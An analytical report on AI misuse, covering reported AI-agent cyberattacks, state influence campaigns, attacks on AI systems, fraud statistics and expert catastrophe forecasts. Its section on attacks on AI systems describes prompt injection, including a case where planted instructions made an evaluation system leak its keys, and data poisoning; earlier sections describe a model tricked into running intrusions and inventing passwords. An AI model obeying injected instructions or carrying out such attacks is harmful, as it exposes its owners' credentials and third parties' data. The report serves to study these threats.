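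People chose the targets, built the system that ran the attacks and tricked the model into taking part. The AI then examined the targets' networks, found and exploited weaknesses, collected passwords, and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each attack. The AI sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as stolen secrets.

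AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that some researchers urged caution about Anthropic's announcement because there was little independent validation. The announcement named no victims and included no technical traces that other security teams could look for on their own networks. The day after publishing it, Anthropic corrected it to say that the attack made thousands of requests in total, often several per second, rather than thousands per second. The mistake does not undermine the main finding, but outsiders could not easily have caught it.

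The 80% to 90% figure is also hard to interpret. If an attack had 50 steps and people carried out five of them, AI would have done 90% of the steps, even if the people's five included choosing the victim and deciding what to steal. Attackers used automatic scanning tools long before language models, so some of the work credited to AI might have been automated anyway. I think the evidence is good enough to accept that a group used AI agents to attack real organisations, but it is much weaker on how much AI increased the damage.

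### Attacks reported in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It is easier to check than the 2025 announcement because it lists internet addresses and other traces that the attackers left. Anthropic says it chose notable rather than typical cases.

| Attackers | What AI did | What people did | Damage |
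|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Ran much of the phishing and data theft, and rebuilt malicious software after security products detected it | Chose targets and adjusted the AI's instructions | Stolen mail from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African government body |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | Explored victims' systems, wrote programs and extracted data | Set broad goals and demanded money | Over a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment-card records |
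| Chinese-speaking group | Scouted foreign governments and searched security products for unknown flaws | Built the automated system and took part in some break-ins | Stolen student data from an education company, and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency |
| One French-speaking activist | Helped write attack tools and ran agents that looked for weaknesses | Chose political targets and published stolen data | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets, and about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |

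Anthropic's evidence about the Russian group fits public reporting that links it to Midnight Blizzard, an espionage group. Part of the campaign targeted hotel guests, and Microsoft published its own report on the method in July 2026. These outside reports make the case more credible than one based on a single company's records.

The damage in these cases was mainly theft rather than disruption of services such as hospitals. One case carried a more physical risk, because the criminals said they could remotely control the current in car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Anthropic reports this only as the criminals' claim.

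The activist's campaign is probably the best evidence that AI lets one person do the work of a team. The activist got into a third of the tracked targets, then built a site where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. But unlike an uplift trial, the campaign provides no comparison with what the same person could have done without AI, and the activist may already have been a skilled programmer. ShinyHunters also carried out large data thefts before this, so we cannot infer from the size of its recent ones how much AI helped.

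AI's effect on speed is clearer. One of the criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud-computing system in about three hours. A security team that reviews alerts once a day would have responded too late. The Russian group also rebuilds its software automatically, which weakens defences that rely on recognising known programs.

More automation did not always mean more harm. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. None of the operations depended on an entirely new type of attack. They relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and outdated software, so ordinary security measures should still prevent many such operations.

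Google's reports describe a similar change over the year. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers had become more productive at research, deception and writing malicious software. In May it described the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw. The flaw let an attacker with a valid password get past the second login check on a widely used administration tool. The criminals planned to attack many organisations at once, but Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, which may have prevented the attack.

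In September, Google also reported that an attacker had used AI agents to steal thousands of passwords and other credentials. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then set up the agents there. ITPro reports that a person supplied a simple prompt and written instructions, and the AI planned, built and ran the operation in less than six hours. Neither SiliconANGLE nor ITPro reports what the attacker later did with the credentials, so the eventual damage is unclear.

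These reports are consistent with a shift from AI assisting attackers to AI carrying out attacks itself, but they don't measure how common this shift is. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that attackers were mostly adding AI to their existing routines, and many probably still are. Public reports are also less likely to cover routine uses of AI than striking new ones.

### State and commercial influence campaigns

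AI has made propaganda cheap to produce, but finding an audience is still difficult. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a report on clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

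The user's reports described a much larger programme, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and activity on over 300 foreign platforms. The posts about Takaichi that OpenAI could find had almost no audience. The user also reported that the platforms had removed nearly 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

| Campaign | Output | Known audience |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaign against Takaichi | Memes, videos and posts on several platforms | At most four views for any video OpenAI found, and 108 for the most-viewed meme on one site |
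| Russia-linked Rybar network | Seven posts from a single prompt | From 57 to over 150,000 views for the six that OpenAI found |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Little visible response |
| One person in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Unknown, with no sign of a wider audience beyond the channels showing the videos |
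| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Daily material for a radio station | Listeners to the station and readers of local news sites, in unknown numbers |

One prompt produced all of the Rybar posts, which makes them useful to compare. The most-viewed post came from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed came from one with 827. OpenAI concludes that the size of the account's following probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. The radio campaign had a similar advantage because the station already had listeners.

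Some campaigns reach readers by placing articles with real news organisations. OpenAI found that African news sites had published articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from a Norwegian university. It found 53 articles under this name but no credible evidence that he existed. A few articles in trusted newspapers may reach more people than thousands on an unknown website.

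Companies that investigate influence campaigns often use the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six. A campaign confined to one community on one platform scores one, and scores rise as the material spreads to other platforms and the mainstream media. Anthropic rated the French agency's network two and the radio campaign four. The scale measures spread, so a high score is not evidence that anybody changed their mind. In the persuasion trial by Velez and colleagues, even people who used a covertly political chatbot for eight weeks barely changed their opinions.

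View counts can also mislead. Anthropic banned an account that was building a platform to influence politics in Malaysia with about a thousand fake social-media accounts. The platform's operators could set how many artificial views a politician's posts should receive, and one request was for a million. A high view count on such a platform may therefore mean only that the customer paid for it. Google Threat Intelligence Group found no case in which AI had given an influence campaign a breakthrough ability.

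A campaign with no audience can still hurt the people it targets. The Chinese user described fake complaints meant to get dissidents' accounts restricted, and a false announcement that one activist had died. OpenAI found evidence online that matched parts of both stories, but it could not confirm that the complaints caused the restriction it found on one dissident's account. To measure this kind of harm, researchers would have to ask the victims whether they had stopped speaking publicly, because view counts and the Breakout Scale do not measure that.

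### Attacks on AI systems themselves

An attacker can also misdirect someone else's AI system. One way, called prompt injection, is to hide instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or a document. The agent may follow the hidden instructions as if they came from its owner, instead of treating the material as information. As with a misaligned agent, the harm depends on what the agent can access.

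Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking criminal placed malicious instructions in an unnamed AI vendor's automatic system for evaluating AI. The system then revealed its keys, which are codes that let software use a paid AI service. The criminal used these keys to continue attacking the vendor and others, and tried similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to do so failed.

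Attackers value stolen keys because the victim pays for their use of AI, and the activity appears to come from the victim's account. An AI company that bans the account may therefore cut off the victim while the attacker moves on to another key. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

An attacker can also corrupt the data used to train an AI system or the software that connects it to other services. Corrupted training data may cause a model to misbehave in particular circumstances, which can be hard to notice in ordinary use. Corrupting the software is closer to a traditional cyberattack and can expose every organisation that installs it.

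In late March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising several popular software projects. One was LiteLLM, which companies use to connect their programs to AI models from different providers. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that the group added credential-stealing software to the projects, then made money from the stolen credentials through partnerships with ransomware and extortion gangs. Google's incident-response teams worked on numerous cases linked to the compromises. The number of victims is unknown, but because LiteLLM is widely used, many companies could have had the keys to their AI services stolen.

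Criminals have also disguised malicious programs as add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw. OpenClaw's marketplace now scans every submission and can block dangerous ones or warn users about them. Google found that attackers had not made a breakthrough in getting past the core security of leading models. For now, a company that uses AI may therefore reduce its risk more by limiting what its agents can access and checking the software around them than by waiting for a model that nobody can mislead.

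### Cathedral's agents in Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that the agents exploited flaws in business software Anthropic used. Cathedral reported the intrusion to Anthropic, so this was a security company's demonstration rather than a case of espionage or extortion.

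According to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which draws on *The Washington Post*, the agents accessed salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Cathedral said its findings had implications for national security.

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it involved a limited set of information from its computing, sales and personnel systems. The agents did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or its trained models. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that the company blocked access the same day, and that it had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national-security risk.

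Both companies have an interest in how people see the incident, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data. But they agree that AI agents got into Anthropic through another firm's software and read confidential information. The incident is useful evidence because simulated networks such as Zero Energy have no security staff. Anthropic had monitoring and people who could respond, which limited the intrusion but did not prevent it.

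The same weakness exists at many other companies. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, said that connecting outside applications to company systems is a huge problem for everyone. Even a company that protects its own software well may depend on suppliers with weak security.

### What these records leave out

AI companies can investigate only what happens on their own services. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no record with any of them. OpenAI learned of the Chinese programme's use of such models only because a member of the programme asked ChatGPT to edit its status reports. Other groups may be using open-weight models without making this mistake.

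Investigators probably catch careless users more often than careful ones. For example, Anthropic linked three Iranian influence campaigns to state institutions partly because the users, though they hid their location, named their employers in their chats. The most disciplined groups may therefore be missing from the public record, which would make hostile use look less sophisticated than it is.

Bans can also look more effective than they are. The Bangladeshi operator had rotated through 29 accounts, and Anthropic expected the operator to keep trying to return. When a company says it disrupted an operation, it has usually closed the accounts it knew about, and the people behind them may continue with another provider or an open-weight model.

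Companies' choices about what to publish can exaggerate how much AI helps attackers. Dramatic cases attract attention, and the companies that publish these reports often sell defensive products. Anthropic followed its account of the 2025 campaign with an argument that Claude's abilities are crucial for cyber defence, and Google's May report promotes the company's own AI tools for finding and repairing flaws. Companies have less reason to publish the many attempts in which AI gave an attacker little or no help, though this does not make the published cases false.

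The count of 832 banned accounts, like METR's list of agent incidents, does not measure how common misuse is. One person may have had several accounts, and others may have gone uncounted because they used stolen keys. Two-thirds of the accounts Anthropic caught made attack tools, but that share may not hold for all attackers who use AI. Security firms could produce a more useful figure by looking for signs of AI in every break-in they investigate and publishing how often they found none.

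## Statistics and cases of AI-enabled fraud

Police forces, regulators and banks count fraud every year, so there are far more figures on fraud than on other misuse of AI. Most of these figures come from victims, who know how much they lost but often don't know how the criminal carried out the fraud. For example, someone deceived by a cloned voice can report the cloning only if they discover it.

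### What AI makes cheaper

AI can copy a person's voice, face or writing style from a few samples, which helps a criminal pose convincingly as a relative or an executive. The criminal still has to find out whom the victim trusts and needs a bank account to receive the money.

To borrow money or open accounts under a false identity, a criminal needs documents and photographs. AI can produce convincing photographs and images of documents, but it can't add a person to a government register or create years of credit history, so criminals often combine fake images with a real person's stolen details.

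Gressel and colleagues found that investment and romance fraud consist mostly of conversation. AI could take over much of that conversation. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes criminals using AI to hold thousands of different conversations and to make videos of celebrities endorsing fake investments. It also reports that gangs in Southeast Asia run many of these frauds using the forced labour of trafficked people. These gangs may save less money by using AI than criminals who pay wages would.

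In job fraud, an applicant uses a false identity to get remote work, for the salary or to get into the employer's computer network. AI can write the application and disguise the applicant's voice or face in an interview, but somebody still has to receive the company laptop. In July 2025, a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers pose as Americans. She kept employers' laptops running in her home so the workers appeared to be in the United States. The scheme reached 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. Employers can make this part of the fraud much harder by meeting new staff in person or checking where the laptops they send are going.

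### The official figures

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, up 26% from 2024. For the first time, it labelled complaints that mentioned AI. There were 22,364 of these, with losses of $893 million.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
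| Business email compromise (deceiving firms into sending payments) | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance fraud and fake family emergencies | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Posing as a government official | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Identity theft | $186 million | $2 million | 0.9% |
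| All complaints, including types not listed | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the losses labelled as AI-related. Fake emergency calls in which criminals imitate a loved one's voice get a lot of attention, but losses from them came to only about $5 million.

The employment row is hard to interpret because the FBI defines employment fraud as cheating someone who believes they have a job, but its discussion of AI in this category covers fake applicants who deceive employers. The FBI notes that these applicants usually want access to a network, so a successful one may cause little immediate financial loss. Any losses would appear later, perhaps under another type of crime.

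The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, compared with just over $12 billion in 2024. About half of the money was lost to investment fraud, according to the FTC's 2026 testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy*. The FTC's database includes reports from the FBI, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice.

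British banks distinguish unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal uses someone's card or account without permission, from authorised fraud, in which the criminal tricks the victim into making the payment. According to the trade body UK Finance, unauthorised losses fell 5% to £703.4 million in 2025, while authorised losses rose 19% to £576.4 million (Payment Expert, 2026). These totals include fraud committed with and without AI.

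Interpol often cites a figure of $442 billion for worldwide fraud losses in 2025, which it attributes to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an industry-backed group. Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* quotes Interpol calling the figure "one estimate" and warning that many losses go unreported. The figure is a rough guide to the size of the problem, and it includes fraud committed without AI.

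INTERPOL (2026) also announced that fraud using AI is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional fraud. Even if the ratio is right, AI may not be the reason. Large, well-organised gangs were probably among the first to adopt AI, and they would make more money than small gangs even without it. To measure AI's contribution, researchers would have to compare similar gangs with and without AI, or the same gang before and after adopting it.

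### How wrong the AI figure could be

The FBI's label applies to any complaint that mentions AI. It misses victims who didn't realise AI was involved, and it can include cases where the criminal didn't use AI. For example, a victim might report losing money to a fake "AI trading" scheme that involved AI only in its sales pitch. The FTC has brought cases against companies that made false claims about AI's power to make money, so such pitches are common enough to matter to the count.

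The FBI reports losses of over $8 billion from all investment fraud and $632 million from cases labelled as AI. It infers from this gap that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is probably true, but the gap alone does not show it, because some of the other frauds may not have used AI. The FBI's figures are also inconsistent, with losses in complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency given as $659 million in one table and $742 million in another.

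Under-reporting has an even larger effect. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) adjusts the FBI's figures for unreported losses. Its estimate of $148.2 billion is about seven times the reported total, which implies that victims report about 14% of their losses. The same adjustment raises AI-labelled losses from $893 million to $6.3 billion. But the FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints service. If the same share of losses were reported to the FBI, the AI figure would be almost $19 billion.

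| Assumption | AI-related losses in 2025 |
|---|---|
| In half of the labelled losses, AI was only part of the sales pitch | $0.4 billion |
| The labelled losses are correct and complete | $0.9 billion |
| Victims report about 14% of losses, as the Consumer Federation assumes | $6.3 billion |
| Victims report 4.8% of losses | $18.6 billion |
| AI played a part in a quarter of the Consumer Federation's total | $37 billion |

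The shares in the first and last rows are illustrative because nobody has measured them. The highest figure is more than 80 times the lowest. Even the middle row depends on assuming that victims of AI-enabled fraud are as likely to complain as victims of other fraud.

The FTC's estimate of fraud losses among older people depends heavily on how much goes unreported. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion to fraud in 2025, but the FTC thinks the true figure was between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion (Rijo (2026), in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). According to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026), the 6% of older victims who lost $100,000 or more accounted for 70% of the reported losses. If people who lose their life savings are much more likely to complain than people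 who lose $200, multiplying all reported losses by the same number to correct for underreporting gives far too high a total.

### Why rising losses do not prove that AI caused them

Losses reported to the FBI were already growing quickly before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They rose by about 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, then by 21% to 33% a year from 2023 to 2025. The increases since 2024 have been larger in dollars, so AI may have contributed, but the growth rate did not jump when new AI tools arrived.

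Causes other than AI could explain much of the growth. More than half of the losses reported in 2025 involved cryptocurrency, which lets criminals move large sums abroad quickly. The FTC finds the increase in its own figures since 2020 came largely from more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. AI could help criminals win enough trust to take such sums, but so could a larger workforce in the scam centres. Victims may also have become more willing to report.

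British figures make a simple link between AI and fraud losses even harder to defend. Losses from authorised fraud, the type in which persuasion matters most, were slightly higher in 2021, at £583.2 million, than in 2025 (City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*). Total fraud losses were £1.17 billion in both 2023 and 2024, and the number of authorised cases fell by 20% in 2024 (Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*). Generative AI was spreading quickly throughout this period. Better defences may have offset any increase in fraud due to AI, in which case the totals are weak evidence of whether AI had an effect.

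UK Finance (2026) nevertheless blames criminals' use of AI and social networks for the 2025 surge. It may be right about individual cases, which its members see every day. But in the same statement it calls for banks to share accountability with technology platforms, and banks have a financial interest in that argument. Investigators could provide better evidence by taking a random sample of fraud cases and recovering the criminals' messages, recordings and software. They could then estimate how often criminals used AI and compare losses in similar cases with and without it.

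### Two fraudulent video calls

The engineering company Arup lost about HK$200 million, or $25 million, to fraud in early 2024. An employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with imitations of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud after contacting head office. Hong Kong police believed the criminals had prepared the video in advance, using public recordings of the real people.

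Arup's approval rules did not prevent 15 payments based on one false story. The company has not published those rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether it required a second approval, whether the employee could bypass it, or whether the criminals deceived a second person too.

Calling the chief financial officer on a number from the company's own directory before the first transfer would probably have stopped the fraud. Requiring independent confirmation from a second approver who had not been on the video call might also have stopped it. The transfers averaged about $1.7 million each, so any rule based on size would have had to apply to their combined total. Otherwise, the criminals could have split the money into payments below the limit.

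The employee had been right to be suspicious, but the video call removed that suspicion because it seemed to be an independent check, when in fact the criminals had arranged it. Better training in spotting fake faces would be a fragile remedy because the fakes keep improving. Calling back on a number the criminals do not control works however good the imitation is.

In a similar fraud in Singapore in March 2025, a finance director at a multinational company transferred about $499,000 after a video call with imitations of senior executives. The director became suspicious when the criminals asked for another $1.4 million, and the company alerted its bank and the police. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong traced the first payment and froze the money before the criminals could withdraw it. Like Arup, the company had failed to check the first request, but it recovered because it reported the fraud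 quickly and the two police forces already had a way to work together.

A few cases like these can dominate the statistics. Businesses reported only 135 AI-related cases of business email compromise to the FBI in 2025, with total losses of $30 million. One more loss the size of Arup's would have nearly doubled that total, so a single company's mistake could cause a large change from one year to the next.

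### Whether fraud can threaten a whole society

Fraud already ruins households. In 2025, 12,444 people aged 60 and over told the FBI they had lost more than $100,000 each, and many retired people have no way to earn that money back. This age group also reported $352 million of the losses labelled as involving AI. The Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna* reports that the British minister Lord Hanson called fraud "one of the defining security issues of our age" at a summit in Vienna in March 2026.

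The economy as a whole can bear these losses more easily. The Consumer Federation's figure of $148 billion is about half a percent of annual US GDP. The losses are spread over the year and over millions of people, so they are unlikely to stop banks or shops from working. Arup, for example, kept operating normally after losing $25 million.

AI-enabled fraud may pose a wider threat, mainly by weakening trust. People lend, hire and pay at a distance because they believe that a voice, face or document usually belongs to the person it seems to. If criminals can imitate all three cheaply, honest people have to prove who they are more often, and others may not believe them. Müller and Choong's listening game provides some evidence for this, since players had become more suspicious of real recordings. Christopher Mufarrige, who runs consumer protection at the FTC, similarly argues that markets depend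 on truthful information and work less efficiently when fraud is common.

Checking identity also costs money, though often less than people fear. A company that changes suppliers' bank details 50 times a month and spends ten minutes on each callback needs about eight hours of staff time a month, which is a small expense compared with a loss of millions. The expense is harder to justify for small payments. Checks also burden some honest people. An employer that hires only people it has met excludes applicants who live far away, and stricter document checks are hardest on people whose papers are incomplete.

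Payment systems have adapted to earlier kinds of fraud. British banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted fraud in 2025, Payment Expert reports, up from 67p in 2024 (TechRound). However, this success seems limited to unauthorised fraud. The 70% figure leaves out £576.4 million that victims were tricked into sending. With those losses included, the £1.68 billion that banks stopped is 57% of the total. UK Finance argues that criminals now get around banks' controls by persuading customers to make the payments, which fits the rise in authorised losses. If so, the controls have pushed some criminals from attacking banks' systems to deceiving customers, where AI helps them most.

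People still use digital payments, and fraud remains a small share of them. About one in 2,500 payments across the British industry was fraudulent in 2025, compared with one in 6,000 made through Open Banking, a system that lets apps start payments directly from a bank account. This comparison, published by the organisation that promotes Open Banking, counts payments rather than money lost. Use of Open Banking has continued to grow, which suggests that fear of fraud is not driving people away from electronic payments in general.

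On this evidence, fraud looks more like a growing financial burden on households and businesses than a threat to how society functions. That could change if many institutions relied on the same identity check and AI made it useless. For example, if several large banks accepted a customer's voice as proof of identity, one good voice-cloning method could expose all of them at once, and they would have to replace the check while criminals were already exploiting it.

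Weaker trust in phone calls could also make other emergencies harder to manage. A hospital that plans to report blood results by telephone when its computers fail, as Hillel Yaffe did, now needs a way to confirm a caller's identity other than recognising a colleague's voice.

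## Expert forecasts and risk estimates

No AI-enabled pandemic or permanent loss of control has happened, so researchers cannot estimate these risks by counting past cases, as banks can with fraud. They have to rely on people's judgements instead, and the estimates depend a good deal on how researchers collect them.

A survey is the quickest method. Researchers ask hundreds or thousands of AI specialists the same questions and report the median answer. Most respondents spend little time on each question, and few have any record of accurate prediction. Structured forecasting takes more effort from fewer people. Participants explain their estimates, read one another's reasons and revise their figures. Organisers usually recruit both specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good results in past forecasting tournaments. Other researchers build a risk model. They split a pathway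 into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities. Carlsmith did this with six premises about power-seeking AI.

### The risk of a human-caused epidemic

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It also asked how the risk would change if AI gained certain abilities or if society took certain precautions. The yearly figures below are the specialists' median estimates, from *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

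| Situation | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No added assumption | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a dangerous virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a dangerous virus, but strong safeguards are in place | 0.4% | 4% |

The ten-year figures come from the formula 1 − (1 − p)^10, where p is the yearly risk. At 1.5% a year, the chance of avoiding such an epidemic is 98.5% in one year and about 86% over ten, so the chance of at least one in ten years is about 14%.

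This calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year and that the years are independent. The specialists made neither assumption, since they forecast only 2028. The risk could grow as models improve, or shrink as defences do. Independence also fails if nobody knows the true yearly risk. Suppose a forecaster says 1.5% because there is a one-in-ten chance that the yearly risk is 15%, and otherwise it is zero. The ten-year risk is then only 8%, because there is a nine-in-ten chance that the risk is zero in all ten years.

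The specialists' 0.4% estimate is a reduction from their estimate of 1.25%. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* lists 0.3%, 1.5% and 0.4% in turn, which can make the reduction seem to start from 1.5%. The 0.4% also assumes strict safeguards, in which the most advanced models are closed and hard to misuse, and companies that sell synthetic DNA have to screen customers and orders. Capable open-weight models are already free to download, so 0.4% does not describe the risk under current safeguards.

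Most participants expected AI to match the virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the specialists' forecasts imply that the yearly risk was already 1.5%.

Later forecasters disagreed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a slightly broader event, a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. They did so before Active Site announced the results of its laboratory trial with novices. The median for 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the two panels had different members, but it suggests that the first panel's specialists overestimated how much one test result would change the risk. They may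 have pictured a distant future in which AI had improved in many other ways too.

After 65 of the 77 forecasters learned that AI had not significantly helped the novices, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%. Estimates had varied widely in the first round, when a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

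*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a single-author risk model, gives figures similar in size to the panels' estimates. It estimates that if AI gave many more science graduates the skills to make a dangerous virus and plan an attack, the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends heavily on how bad such an epidemic would be. The agreement with the panels is only mildly reassuring, because the model also relies on expert judgement.

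### Estimates of an AI catastrophe

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. One group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5%. Another group got a version of the question specifying that people would be unable to control the AI, and its median was 10%. Adding a condition can't make an outcome more likely, so the wording itself probably affected the answers.

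A year earlier, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median AI specialist gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster about 2%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.4%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had four months to discuss their reasons and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

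The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a continuing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the May and June 2026 round, which used the same definition of a catastrophe. Panelists considered a slow future, in which AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks.

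| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

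The experts and superforecasters on the panel thought a smaller disaster was likely. For an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The threshold for deaths is low, since many plane crashes kill more than 50 people. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure. Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts on this question, so the gap between the groups in 2022 may be specific to the most extreme outcomes, or may have narrowed since.

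*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports much higher figures from a study in late 2025. Over three rounds, 272 experts rated 24 risks. They judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030 if nothing changed, and five more than 10% likely even with practical precautions. A catastrophe here could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The death toll the institute's panel considered was more than 700 times as high, and the financial threshold is even easier to reach.

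The definitions do not explain the whole difference. The institute's experts gave a 25% chance that the smaller disaster, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Combined with their 62% estimate for 2050, this implies only about a 15% chance of an AI-driven event by 2031 that killed 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. If Noetel's 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be above 85%. Overlap between the risks lowers that figure, and some of them are gradual harms, such as unemployment, that the institute's panel might not count as events. Even so, some of the experts who rated the 18 risks probably did not check what their answers implied together.

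Reports on forecasts can also introduce errors. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the continuing panel after readers pointed out that one question had asked people to predict the panel's later verdict, not to say how likely they thought the outcome was.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some of the 2022 tournament's questions now have answers, and forecasters underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely and specialists 8.6%. Across that question and three tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

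More recent forecasts have the same problem. In spring 2026, the median expert on the continuing panel predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

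By contrast, forecasters overestimated what people would achieve with AI. In Active Site's trial, 5.2% of the novices with AI completed the core tasks. The median superforecaster had predicted 16% and the median virologist 40%, although the virologists knew the most about laboratory work. This is only one trial, but the result fits the gap between test scores and practical use that Bengio and colleagues describe. A forecaster who underestimates progress on tests and overestimates practical use makes two errors that partly cancel out in an estimate of risk, but nobody knows by how much.

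The most accurate forecasters disagree about the long-term danger. On the 38 tournament questions with known answers, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views on existential risk. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The record therefore gives no good reason to prefer the specialists' 12% to the superforecasters' 2%, or the reverse.

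### A model of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Cybercrime offers more data, because attacks happen every day. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report led by the research organisation SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four quantities:

Expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

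Suppose 100 gangs each attack 20 companies a year, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raised each of these four numbers by only 50%, the damage would be about five times as large, at $101 million. Errors also multiply, so if each of the four estimates is double the true value, the estimated total is 16 times too high.

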